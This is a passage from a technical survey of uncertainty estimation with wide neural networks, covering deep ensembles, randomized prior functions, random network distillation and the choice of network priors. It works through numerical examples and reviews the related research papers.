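The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their starting functions $f_0$, whose covariance is $\kappa$. The solution above is linear in $f_0$, so in the infinite-width limit the trained members are Gaussian too. Their mean at $x$ is $a(x)^\top y$ and their variance is

$$\kappa(x, x) - 2\, a(x)^\top \kappa(X, x) + a(x)^\top \kappa(X, X)\, a(x).$$

Lee and colleagues derived this formula and pointed out that it does not generally correspond to sampling from a posterior. Gradient descent corrects the starting function as Matheron's rule corrects a draw from the prior. But the rule requires the same kernel for the draw and the correction, whereas the network's starting function is drawn using $\kappa$ and corrected using $\Theta$.

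A case with one training input and one test input makes the difference concrete. Let the initialisation kernel be 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and let the tangent kernel be 2 and 0.8. The labels have no noise. Training then gives the error at the training input a weight of $a = 0.8/2 = 0.4$, and the variance at the test input is

$$1 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4^2 \times 1 = 0.76 .$$

The ensemble's variance matches neither the posterior variance under the initialisation kernel, which is $1 - 0.5^2/1 = 0.75$, nor the posterior variance under the tangent kernel, which is $2 - 0.8^2/2 = 1.68$.

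A different prior does not account for it either. The ensemble's mean prediction is 0.4 times the label. If a Gaussian process has prior variance 1 at both inputs, as the untrained ensemble does, its posterior mean is 0.4 times the label only if the prior covariance is 0.4. The posterior variance would then be $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. Bayes' rule derives the posterior mean and variance from the same kernel, and no kernel with these prior variances gives both the ensemble's mean and its variance.

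The value of 0.76 is consistent with the lower bound for any predictor. If the label is zero, a trained member outputs $f_0(x) - 0.4\, f_0(x_1)$ at the test input, where $x_1$ is the training input. This is the error from guessing $f_0(x)$ as $0.4\, f_0(x_1)$. The best guess would use a weight of 0.5 and have an expected squared error of 0.75. The expected squared gap between the two guesses is $(0.5 - 0.4)^2 \times 1 = 0.01$, which brings the total to 0.76. An infinite ensemble of wide networks is therefore conservative relative to the posterior under the initialisation kernel, but not relative to the posterior under the tangent kernel, because its variance is less than half of that posterior's.

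Much of that second gap comes from the kernel's scale. With noise-free labels, halving the tangent kernel leaves the posterior mean unchanged and halves the variance, to 0.84. The ensemble's 0.76 would then be about 10% too small.

The conflict disappears in two cases. If only the last layer is trained, the tangent kernel reduces to the initialisation kernel and each trained network is an exact posterior sample, but the hidden layers remain random. The kernels are also proportional if $\varphi$ is the identity and the network has no bias terms. In the one-hidden-layer formula, the second term then equals the first, so $\Theta = 2\kappa$, but such a network can represent only linear functions.

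Lee and colleagues checked the formula on 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units and trained on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs matched the predictions throughout training. The final distribution was similar to the exact posterior under the initialisation kernel, but noticeably different. They also found that the linear approximation gets worse as the dataset grows, unless the network gets wider too.

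*Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares scaling laws for gradient descent and Bayesian inference in infinitely wide networks trained on handwritten digits. The paper argues that if the scaling laws are similar, the ensemble's variance can be read as a true Bayesian credible interval. Similar scaling alone would not be enough to justify that reading, because two variances can shrink at the same rate and still differ by a constant factor.

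### Adding the missing randomness

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) gives a way to train all the layers and still obtain posterior samples. A network's output is linear in its last-layer weights, so its starting function $f_0(x)$ equals $J(x)\,w_0$, where $w_0$ contains the random starting weights of the last layer and zeros for all the earlier layers. An ordinary starting function is therefore an incomplete draw from the prior over the linearised network's weights, because training adjusts the weights of every layer but only the last layer's entries in $w_0$ are random.

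The repair fills in the zeros. For each ensemble member, He and colleagues draw a second set of weights from the starting distribution, set its last layer to zero, and call the result $\theta^*$. They then add the function

$$\delta(x) = J(x)\, \theta^*$$

to the network's output and keep it frozen during training. This is a randomised prior function, but one built from the member's own gradients rather than from a separate network.

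For fixed starting weights, $\delta$ is Gaussian, and its covariance is the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the earlier layers. In the infinite-width limit that covariance is the same for all starting weights, which makes $\delta$ independent of $f_0$. The covariances therefore add up to

$$\kappa + (\Theta - \kappa) = \Theta .$$

Because $\delta$ is frozen, it doesn't change the gradients with respect to the trainable weights, so training still follows the tangent kernel. The starting function and the correction now use the same kernel, so each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior under $\Theta$. Zanger and colleagues later built a target for RND the same way.

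In the two-point case, $\delta$ has variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.3. After training it contributes

$$1 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.4^2 \times 1 = 0.92$$

to the variance at the test input, and $0.76 + 0.92 = 1.68$, as required. Adding an ordinary frozen network of the same design, as in the 2018 algorithm, would double the starting covariance to $2\kappa$. With noise-free labels the variance would be 1.52, still not a posterior variance under either kernel.

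The extra computation is modest. Evaluating $\delta$ is about as much work as three passes through the network, and its values on a fixed training set only need to be computed once. Each ensemble member stores three sets of weights instead of one, and several networks still have to be trained.

### Noise in the labels

For noisy labels, He and colleagues use the penalty form of Lemma 3 from the 2018 paper on randomised priors, which pulls each member's weights towards their starting values. They chose the starting values over an independent random anchor because the linear approximation holds only near the start of training, and because reusing them saves memory.

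Without $\delta$, the 2018 method does not become exact in the infinite-width limit, even though Lemma 3 is exact for a linear model and infinitely wide networks behave as linear models. Added noise and a penalty replace $\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ with $(\Theta(X,X) + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$ in the correction, but the starting function still has covariance $\kappa$. The table gives the variance at the test input in the two-point case, without noise and with a noise variance of 1.

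| Method | No label noise | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training only the last layer (posterior under $\kappa$) | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Training all layers, without $\delta$ | 0.76 | 0.876 |
| Training all layers, with $\delta$ (posterior under $\Theta$) | 1.68 | 1.787 |

He et al. prove that the order of the rows holds generally in the infinite-width limit. At every input, and for every weighted sum of predictions, an infinite ensemble with $\delta$ has at least as much variance as one without it, which has at least as much as the posterior under the initialisation kernel. The first inequality holds because $\delta$ is independent and so can only add variance. The second follows from the same comparison with the best linear guess that produced the 0.01 above.

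The theorem compares the size of the variances, not their accuracy. A larger variance helps if standard ensembles are overconfident and hurts if they are not. He et al. accept that nobody can say in general whether they are, because a real model never matches the process that generated the data. They expect the larger variance to help mainly when the test data differ from the training data.

### Experiments with the repaired ensembles

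The closest test of the theory was a small regression problem with 20 training points in two clusters, drawn from $x \sin x$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. He and colleagues used ensembles of 20 networks with two hidden layers of 512 units, for which they could compute the posterior exactly. The variances of the ensemble with $\delta$ matched the posterior under the tangent kernel. Standard ensembles and the randomised-prior version without $\delta$ had similar means but were overconfident away from the data. In small ensembles, however, adding $\delta$ made the mean prediction less accurate, because each member started with more randomness. He and colleagues suggest using separate networks for the mean and the uncertainty.

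A larger test used 2008 flight-delay records in date order. Each ensemble had five networks, trained on the first 700,000 flights, and predicted blocks of 100,000 flights from later in the year. The repaired ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones on the block right after the training data. On later blocks, where conditions had changed more, their performance degraded less than that of the standard ensembles. They also had lower error on the predictions each method was most confident about.

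For images, He and colleagues treated classification as regression on labels of 0 and 1, then used held-out data to adjust the confidence. They trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters from the NotMNIST dataset, counting every answer on a letter as wrong. The repaired ensembles made about 0.2% more errors on digits than the other ensembles. But on the mixture, their error was more than 15% lower among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6. Their results were also close to those of the exact tangent-kernel posterior, which is better evidence for the theory than the lower error.

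The advantage did not carry over clearly to colour photographs. After training on CIFAR-10 and testing on a mixture with house numbers, the repaired ensembles were among the most accurate on familiar images, but their confidence predicted errors no better than that of the other methods. The results also depended on a scaling factor for the labels, which He and colleagues tuned for each method using held-out accuracy. When they used one fixed value for all methods, the repaired ensembles became slightly less accurate on familiar images and better on the mixture. Multiplying the labels by a constant has the same effect as dividing the prior's standard deviation by it, so the size of the uncertainty depended on a tuned setting as well as on the network's design.

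### Noise and prior means with a single network

Many users need only one mean prediction and a variance, not a set of posterior samples. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues showed in 2024 how to get the mean for noisy data from one network. They add no noise to the labels and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f(x_i; \theta)\big)^2 + \beta_N \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2 .$$

In the infinite-width limit, the result is the posterior mean under the tangent kernel, with prior mean $f_0$ and noise variance $N\beta_N$. Keeping the penalty strength $\beta_N$ constant as data accumulate therefore implies ever noisier labels. For a noise variance of 0.01, $\beta_N$ should be $10^{-4}$ with 100 examples and $10^{-5}$ with 1,000. Adding $f_0(x_i)$ to every label before training and subtracting $f_0(x)$ from every prediction afterwards makes the prior mean zero.

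That derivation assumed that a wide network stays close to its linear approximation when training includes the penalty. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) proved this. Earlier proofs relied on the training error shrinking exponentially to zero, but here the penalty stops the network from fitting the labels exactly. The new proof instead shows that the gradient of the whole objective shrinks exponentially, so the weights move only a bounded distance. The gap between the network and its linear approximation then falls as $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor. In experiments on synthetic data and three large regression datasets, the gap shrank as the networks got wider.

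The 2025 paper also extends the shift to any prior mean $m$ by training $f(x; \theta) - f(x; \theta_0) + m(x)$. In one experiment, $m$ was a network already trained on a related task, and this lowered test error most when the new task had 20 examples or fewer.

The variance across an ensemble trained with these methods is not the posterior variance. In the infinite-width limit, shifted networks with different starting weights converge to the same function, so their variance is zero everywhere. With the penalty but no shift, the variance in the two-point case with a noise variance of 1 is 0.804. This is below even the 0.875 of the posterior under the initialisation kernel, because the members' labels contain no random noise. The 2024 paper therefore estimates the variance separately, with the extra predictors described in the previous section. With a full set of label patterns, its upper bound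 exceeds the posterior variance by at most a quarter of the prior variance.

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) also replaces the ensemble with a single model, which estimates the variance of an infinite ensemble of wide networks.

### Networks of ordinary width

The posterior interpretation depends on a kernel that doesn't change during training, but useful networks learn features, which changes the kernel. One solution is to linearise the network explicitly and train the linear version. Bobby He and colleagues describe a variant of this in which each ensemble member is an exact posterior sample at any width, under the tangent kernel of that member's own random weights.

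Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, linearise the network after ordinary training instead. For each ensemble member, they add Gaussian noise to the trained weights and train the linear model from there until it fits the data again. With squared error, the members are samples from a Gaussian process posterior whose kernel comes from the gradients of the trained network. Training starts close to a solution, so it can be about ten times faster than training a deep ensemble. They report uncertainty estimates at least as good as those of leading methods. *AdaptNTK* (2026) uses the same kind of kernel to compute the variance directly for neural network potentials, which predict the energies of arrangements of atoms. It also uses the kernel to choose new training examples.

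A kernel taken from a trained network reflects the features the network learned, which probably makes it more relevant to the task. But it depends on the labels, so it isn't strictly a prior, and the guarantee that exact posteriors are calibrated on average over draws from the prior no longer applies. In Wilson and colleagues' method, the variance of the added noise multiplies the final variance, so the user still has to set the scale.

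Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, raise a more general objection. They study models that have more random hidden features than training examples and train only the output weights, starting from zero. The variance of such an ensemble equals the expected squared difference between the predictions of one member and an infinitely wide model. It measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, and in general it has no Bayesian interpretation. Earlier analyses often assumed Gaussian features, which make this variance proportional to a Gaussian process posterior variance, but typical network features are not Gaussian. With few input dimensions, a feature's values on the training set can determine its value everywhere else.

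This variance has a different source from the 0.76 in the two-point case. In Dern and colleagues' analysis, all members start from the zero function and differ only in their random features, so their disagreement vanishes as the width grows. In the infinite-width analysis, all members share the same features, and their disagreement comes entirely from their random starting functions. A real ensemble of finite networks has both kinds of variance, and adding $\delta$ does not remove the variance from finite width.

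## 2020 to 2024: What the choice of prior changes

Every variance in the previous sections depends on a kernel. In RND, the design of the target network, the scale of its random weights and the way the user prepares the inputs determine that kernel implicitly. Two people who run RND on the same data with different targets are therefore using different priors, and they can disagree about which inputs are unfamiliar.

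### What a random network implies about functions

Take the network with one hidden layer from the previous section and use the most common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\varphi(z) = \max(0, z)$. If $\theta$ is the angle between two inputs, the initialisation kernel is

$$\kappa(x, x') = \frac{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert x' \rVert}{2\pi}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

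The prior variance at $x$ is $\lVert x \rVert^2/2$, so the function's typical size grows in proportion to the input's length. The correlation between two outputs depends only on the angle between the inputs. It is 0.88 at 30 degrees, 0.32 at 90 degrees and 0 for opposite inputs. One noise-free observation therefore removes 78% of the variance at an input 30 degrees away, but only 10% at a perpendicular one.

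Under this prior, the function's values at an input $x$ and its double $2x$ have a correlation of 1. A noise-free observation at $x$ therefore reduces the posterior variance at $2x$ to zero, so a familiar image with every pixel value doubled counts as fully familiar. Random bias terms would change this, but many networks start with their biases at zero.

Depth affects how fast the functions vary. The correlation between outputs at perpendicular inputs rises from 0.32 with one hidden layer to 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. One noise-free observation then leaves 90%, 76% and 63% of the prior variance at a perpendicular input, respectively, so a deeper target of this kind gives unfamiliar inputs less uncertainty relative to the prior. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, compare images patch by patch. If they also average over positions, a pattern that has moved still counts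 as similar.

### The scale of the prior

Suppose we multiply the kernel by a constant $c$. With noise-free labels the posterior variance becomes

$$c\,k(x,x) - c\,k_*^\top (cK)^{-1} c\,k_* = c\,\big(k(x,x) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*\big).$$

Every variance grows by the same factor, so the scale affects calibration but not the ranking of inputs.

With label noise, $c$ no longer factors out of the posterior variance, because multiplying the prior by $c$ also effectively divides the noise variance by $c$. The ranking of predictions by uncertainty can then change. In the earlier example with two independent weights, only one of them observed, raising the prior variance from 1 to 10 increases one prediction's posterior variance from 0.5 to 0.91. The posterior variance of the other prediction, which depends on the unobserved weight, rises from 0.36 to 3.6, making it the more uncertain of the two.

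Standard RND adds no label noise, so in theory the scale of its target shouldn't affect detection. Ciosek and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying the scale of the target's initial weights from 0.01 to 10, and found that the AUROC was fairly stable only within about one order of magnitude. One likely reason is that the effect of scaling the weights compounds across layers. In a four-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies the output by 10,000, and a predictor that starts from ordinary weights may not fit such a target in the training time available. The remaining error on familiar images would then obscure the difference in error between familiar and unfamiliar images, which the detector relies on.

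In an agent with additive prior functions, the scale matters for another reason, because the prior function is part of a value estimate and its size is therefore in units of reward. Osband and colleagues multiplied each prior network by a constant $\beta$ and tried a range of values. On the chain problems, they chose their factor of ten by measuring the largest grid the agent solved within 50,000 episodes. In cartpole swing-up, agents with a small $\beta$ soon learned to leave the cart still and earned nothing. Agents with a large $\beta$ took longer to unlearn their initial estimates, though Osband and colleagues expected them to succeed eventually.

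Making the prior too small is a worse mistake than making it too large, because the agent never collects the data that would correct it. This favours large priors for exploration, whether or not they describe anyone's beliefs about the rewards. Osband and colleagues also varied $\beta$ in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but their results are weak evidence for any particular value because they averaged over only three runs per setting and the ensemble members shared convolutional layers to save computation.

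### Normalising the inputs to a frozen target

A frozen target network can't adjust its weights to inputs that are very large, very small or nearly constant, as an ordinary network can. Burda and colleagues warn that without normalisation the target's output may hardly vary between observations and so carry little information about them. They therefore subtract a running mean from each input dimension, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They initialise these statistics by running a random agent before training starts. The target and predictor receive the normalised inputs, but the policy network does not.

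The ReLU kernel above shows how much this can matter. Suppose an image has many pixels, each varying independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The angle between two such images, as vectors, is about 8 degrees, and one noise-free observation of the first leaves only 2% of the prior variance at the second. Subtracting the mean only moves the origin, so the images contain the same information, but they are now nearly perpendicular and 90% of the variance remains.

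Normalisation is therefore a choice of prior as well as an aid to training. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every pixel equal importance, including pixels that almost never change. If a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.1 rises 1 above its mean, its normalised value is 10, which clipping reduces to 5. The running statistics also drift as the agent reaches new places, so the target's output for the same raw screen slowly changes, even though the target is a fixed function of the normalised input. The posterior variance has no counterpart to this drift.

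### How the action enters the network

A dispute in offline reinforcement learning tested how much the target's design matters. There, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything out, so it cannot discover if its value estimates for actions missing from the data are far too high. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed subtracting the exploration bonus rather than adding it. They subtract it from the estimated value of the next action, where the overestimates arise. Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would achieve little, since the recorded actions are familiar and have a low bonus.

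RND performed poorly as the bonus, though it had seemed the natural choice. On data from a simulated two-legged walker, Rezaeifar and colleagues found that RND's prediction errors for recorded actions had almost the same distribution as those for random actions, shuffled actions and recorded actions with added noise. A conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an action and reconstructs it given the state, separated the recorded actions from the others well, so they used its reconstruction error as the bonus instead. They suggested that random convolutional networks capture meaningful features of images, but that random networks don't do the same for a robot's joint positions and forces.

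Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) and got the opposite result. Their target and predictor were both four-layer networks that received the state and the action joined into one vector, as before. RND separated recorded from altered actions about as well as a trained ensemble of 25 value functions. The only relevant difference they found in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than its target. Such a predictor may be unable to fit the target even on familiar inputs, and the misfit would hide the posterior variance. Nikulin and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, because the earlier paper did not list the settings behind its published result.

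Good detection still didn't produce a good agent. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value function and trained the policy to do little more than minimise the bonus. Because the bonus was lowest for the recorded actions, the policy should have learned to copy them. With most target designs, however, the bonus stayed far too high, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones.

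One design worked. In feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), the network processes the action, and the state then scales and shifts the hidden units:

$$\gamma(s) \odot h(a) + \beta(s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In a toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions, the gradients of the bonus under FiLM pointed smoothly to the right action from everywhere. With the state and action simply joined together, they were noisy and pointed to it only from close by.

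The kernels of the two designs differ in a way that fits this result, though it doesn't prove the cause. The walker's state has 17 numbers and its action has 6. If all of them are standardised and joined, a familiar state with an unrelated action is still at an angle of only about 42 degrees from the recorded pair. In the one-layer ReLU kernel, one observation leaves 39% of the variance there, compared with 90% for an unrelated state and action. The state dominates because it has more dimensions. With FiLM, if $\gamma$, $h$ and $\beta$ are independent random functions with mean zero, the covariance before the next nonlinearity is

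$$k_\gamma(s,s')\,k_h(a,a') + k_\beta(s,s').$$

The similarity between actions is now weighted by the similarity between states. An action recorded in one state therefore provides little information about the same action in a very different state, which is a sensible assumption for a walking robot.

With a FiLM target, the agent averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets. The best method without an ensemble averaged 73.6, and the leading ensemble methods, which used up to 500 networks, averaged 84.4 to 85.7. On six maze tasks, the agent averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for the best ensemble method and 63.0 for the best method without an ensemble.

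The predictor's design also mattered, although the predictor is not part of the prior. On six tasks with the same FiLM target, average scores ranged from 67.3 to 99.9 depending on how the predictor combined state and action. Nikulin and colleagues also found that a predictor larger than the target sometimes copied it too well on unfamiliar inputs, so they kept the two similar in size, against earlier advice. They chose these settings by the agent's score. A prior selected this way may be very useful, but its success is not evidence that it describes how real value functions vary. The case also shows that two targets can both detect unfamiliar actions yet produce bonuses whose gradients differ greatly in how well they guide a policy.

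### Predictions for several inputs at once

The comparisons so far evaluate uncertainty one input at a time, which can hide most of what a prior contributes. Suppose one model describes a coin as fair, while another says the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both assign probability 1/2 to heads on the next toss, so scoring single tosses cannot distinguish them. But the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1024 under the first model and 1/2 under the second. A prediction for one input is called marginal, and a prediction for a set of outcomes together is called joint. The joint prediction shows whether the uncertainty comes from noise in each toss or from ignorance about the coin.

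The same applies to an ensemble of classifiers. If all members give a probability of one half at two unfamiliar inputs, the labels are independent under the ensemble's joint prediction. If each member is confident and half of them disagree with the other half, the marginal predictions are still one half, but seeing one label tells us a great deal about the other. An agent needs to know about this dependence to decide whether an experiment is worthwhile.

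*The Neural Testbed* (2021) introduced a benchmark for joint predictions, made up of small classification problems whose labels come from randomly generated networks. Several popular Bayesian methods did badly at joint prediction. The paper also tested its agents on bandit problems, which involve repeatedly picking one of several options and seeing only that option's reward. The agents' performance on these problems correlated strongly with the quality of their joint predictions, but not significantly with the quality of their marginal predictions. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the benchmark as a sanity check on small, artificial tasks, which seems right.

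Prior functions have their clearest advantage on this measure. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with and without prior functions and found, in theory and experiments, that prior functions can significantly improve joint predictions. Bootstrapping helped further when the signal-to-noise ratio varied between inputs. This agrees with the linear case, where the prior draw and label noise have separate roles.

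*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that after tuning, all the methods it compared made marginal predictions of similar quality. Their joint predictions differed, and ensembles needed prior functions to do well when data were scarce. The paper's own method, the epinet mentioned earlier, did better than the other methods for less computation. The epinet receives the ordinary network's last-layer features along with a random vector $z$. Each value of $z$ plays the part of one ensemble member:

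$$\text{output}(x, z) = \text{base}(x) + \text{trained part}(x, z) + \text{frozen prior}(x, z).$$

In the benchmark experiments, the trained part had two hidden layers of only 15 units each. Its gradients do not flow back into the features, so training it does not change how the base network represents the inputs.

The benchmark's labels come from random networks, so a random network is by construction a good prior for them. The match is even closer in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), because the epinet's frozen part includes an ensemble of networks sampled from the distribution of the model that generated the data. Such experiments can show whether a method makes good use of a correct prior, but not whether random networks are a good prior for photographs, robots or molecules.

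The distillation error is also a marginal measure. It gives a single number for each input, and squaring the errors at one input discards how they relate to the errors at another. The unsquared errors can still give a joint estimate. In the zero-label argument, each output's error is a posterior sample, so multiplying the errors at two inputs and averaging over the outputs estimates the covariance between them.

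Researchers have since applied prior functions outside reinforcement learning. Yang, Kissas and Perdikaris (2022), in *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks Using Randomized Priors*, add them to networks that learn to solve physical equations, to control the output where there are no training data. They call the approach frequentist, which shows that using a random prior does not require a Bayesian claim. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses epistemic networks to choose batches of molecules. Joint predictions matter for this task because two promising molecules with strongly correlated outcomes are partly redundant in the same batch. The paper treats pretraining and a well-chosen architecture as ways to obtain a meaningful prior over functions, and notes that a penalty on the distance from the starting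 weights controls how far training departs from that prior. In 2026 Zanger and colleagues changed the target so that its kernel matches the one that governs training.

### Is a random network a reasonable prior?

The strongest criticism of these priors began on Twitter in late 2019, and Gelada and Buckman set it out in a blog post shortly afterwards. They accept Bayesian inference in general but argue that no one has shown that the usual priors over network weights are good.

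Gelada and Buckman compare two networks. One represents the true function, and the other was trained on the correct data plus some wrongly labelled examples, which large networks can fit perfectly. Both agree with all the correct data, so they have the same likelihood. If the prior gives them similar probability, the posterior does too, and the uncertainty at the wrongly labelled inputs never shrinks, however much correct data arrive elsewhere. They call such a prior generalisation-agnostic.

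They suspect that the standard Gaussian prior over weights is of this kind, because it gives similar density to nearby weights, and training moves the weights only slightly whether or not the labels are corrupted. Bayesian networks still give reasonable results in practice, and they suggest this may be because the approximations are so poor that the results have little to do with the true posterior. They label this part of the argument speculation.

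Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, had already answered the remarks on Twitter. He argues that the prior over functions is what matters. He agrees that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous, because it would be white noise, with unrelated values at neighbouring inputs. But when a vague prior is placed over the weights of a convolutional network, the architecture gives the functions structure. A network's ability to fit random labels shows which functions the prior allows (what he calls its support), but not how probable they are, which depends on the model's inductive biases. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) develops this distinction and offers the convolutional network as an example of wide support combined with good biases for images.

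A Gaussian process with two inputs shows that Wilson is right on this point. If the prior variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.99, the values 1 and 1 have a prior density about $10^{43}$ times that of the corrupted pair, 1 and −1, although the process can fit both pairs exactly. In a linearised network, the corrupted pair would also need a larger change in the weights, but either change would look tiny when spread over millions of weights. So small changes in the weights do not imply that the prior gives good and bad functions equal probability. But if the correlation is 0, both pairs are equally probable, an observation at one input does not change the variance at the other, and the objection holds in full.

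The demand for evidence still stands. A smooth kernel guarantees that the variance falls near the data, but not that it falls at the right rate or in the right directions. Wilson concedes that the prior will be imperfect, but argues that the alternative, ordinary training, ignores epistemic uncertainty altogether. This is a good reason to prefer some prior to none, but it doesn't justify trusting the size of the resulting variance.

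Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) had raised a related Bayesian objection in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*. They argued that independent Gaussian priors on the weights do little to specify the resulting functions, which may behave in unforeseen ways outside the training data. They instead state the prior in terms of data. They add noise to the training inputs and train the model to be uncertain at the altered inputs, on the hypothesis that uncertainty near the edge of the data will spread outwards. In a one-dimensional test, this prevented the overconfidence that a network with the standard prior showed away from the data. The user still has to make a judgement about similarity, but makes it explicitly by choosing how much noise to add.

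The harm from the standard prior is clearest when test inputs differ from the training data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging* (2021) examines networks sampled accurately from their posterior. On pixelated photographs, such a network did 25% worse than an ordinarily trained one, although it did over 5% better on clean images. The paper traces the problem to directions in the input that never vary in training, such as the always-blank pixels at the border of handwritten digit images. The weights on these pixels keep their random prior values, as in anchored ensembles. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets them near zero, so the network ignores noise in the border. The same noise changes the sampled networks' predictions at random.

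This behaviour is partly desirable in a novelty detector, because a lit border is new. But the prior alone determines the size of the response. In a linear model with unit prior variance on each weight, 100 border pixels with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 add $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ to the posterior variance, whether or not the border is relevant to the task.

Another dispute concerns "cold" posteriors. Cooling a posterior means raising its density to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1, and rescaling it, which concentrates it on the best-fitting weights. If this improves predictions, something in the prior or the likelihood must be wrong. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) says the debate raises the possibility that narrower distributions generalise better. Izmailov and colleagues, whose long sampling runs came closest to the true posterior, found little sign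 of the effect when they trained without data augmentation (adding altered copies of each image). Augmentation makes it unclear how many independent observations the data contain, so the likelihood may be at fault rather than the prior.

In the linear Gaussian model, cooling multiplies the posterior covariance by $T$ and does not change the mean. It therefore shrinks every variance by the same factor, just as rescaling the prior does in the noise-free case. Cooling can correct an ensemble variance or a distillation error that is too large everywhere, but not a kernel that treats the wrong inputs as similar.

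## 2026: Distillation error as ensemble variance in very wide networks

Rescaling a distillation error correctly requires knowing how large it should be, and the 2020 bound gives only a lower limit. In February 2026, Zanger and colleagues posted a calculation of the error's exact size for infinitely wide networks, using the formulas that describe a trained ensemble. For these networks, half the distillation error has the same distribution as the variance of a deep ensemble. With a specially built target, the unsquared error is a sample from a Bayesian posterior with its mean removed.

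### From the random start to the converged error

Take one output of the predictor, $u_t(x)$, after training for a time $t$, and the matching output $g(x)$ of the frozen target. Their difference $e_t(x) = u_t(x) - g(x)$ is the signed error, and the distillation error is the average of its square over the outputs. The predictor's labels are the target's outputs, so the amount by which it misses its label at a training input $x_i$ is $e_t(x_i)$. The target never changes, so the signed error changes exactly as the predictor does:

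$$\frac{d e_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, e_t(x_i),$$

where $\Theta$ is the predictor's tangent kernel. At infinite width $\Theta$ is constant, and once training has converged,

$$e_\infty(x) = e_0(x) - a(x)^\top e_0(X), \qquad a(x)^\top = \Theta(x, X)\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1}.$$

All the randomness is in $e_0 = u_0 - g$, the difference between two untrained networks with independent weights. Each of them is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero. The covariances of independent functions add up even when one function is subtracted from the other, so $e_0$ has covariance $\kappa_e = \kappa_u + \kappa_g$, the sum of the two initialisation kernels. The converged error is a linear function of $e_0$. It is therefore Gaussian with mean zero and variance

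$$\kappa_e(x, x) - 2\, a(x)^\top \kappa_e(X, x) + a(x)^\top \kappa_e(X, X)\, a(x).$$

This is the formula for the variance of a trained ensemble, with $\kappa_e$ in place of $\kappa$. An ensemble member minus the ensemble's mean is $f_0(x) - a(x)^\top f_0(X)$, so training does the same thing to one random network there as it does to the difference of two in RND. If predictor, target and ensemble members all share one design, $\kappa_e = 2\kappa$ and

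$$\mathbb{E}\big[e_\infty(x)^2\big] = 2\, \mathrm{Var}\big(f_\infty(x)\big).$$

In the two-point example from the section on wide ensembles, the ensemble variance at the test input was 0.76, so the expected distillation error there is 1.52.

The calculation doesn't use the task's labels, because in an infinitely wide ensemble they affect only the mean. The zero-label argument of 2018, which was exact for linear models, therefore also applies to infinitely wide networks.

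The February version of the paper has two slips that matter to anyone who copies its formulas. Corollary 3.2 leaves out a factor of two when it equates the expected squared error with the ensemble variance, although its proof sketch divides by two and Theorem 3.4 includes the factor. Equation 6, which gives the output of a trained network, has a minus sign that should be a plus. With the minus sign, a network that starts at 0.5 on a training input with label 1 would end at 0 instead of 1. The derivation in the appendix ends with the correct sign. Neither slip affects the main results, whose proofs use the correct forms. Zanger's dissertation from May, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), repeats both slips. Zanger and colleagues presented the paper in August at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

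### When halving the error is right

The factor of two comes from the predictor's random initialisation, as in the linear case. Subtracting the predictor's initial output from its predictions, both during and after training, removes this contribution. The signed error then starts as $-g$, and the expected distillation error equals the ensemble variance without being halved.

Halving the error also gives the ensemble variance only if the two networks have the same design. Suppose the target in the two-point example has prior variance 1 at both inputs but a covariance of 0.2 between them instead of 0.5. Its share of the error is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.4^2 = 1$. Adding the predictor's 0.76 gives 1.76, half of which is 0.88, about 16% more than the ensemble variance. The weight of 0.4 is the same for both shares because it depends only on the predictor's tangent kernel. The target determines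 how the error varies before training, and the predictor's design determines how fitting the training inputs changes the error elsewhere. This is one reason the predictor's architecture can matter as much as it did in the offline experiments with FiLM.

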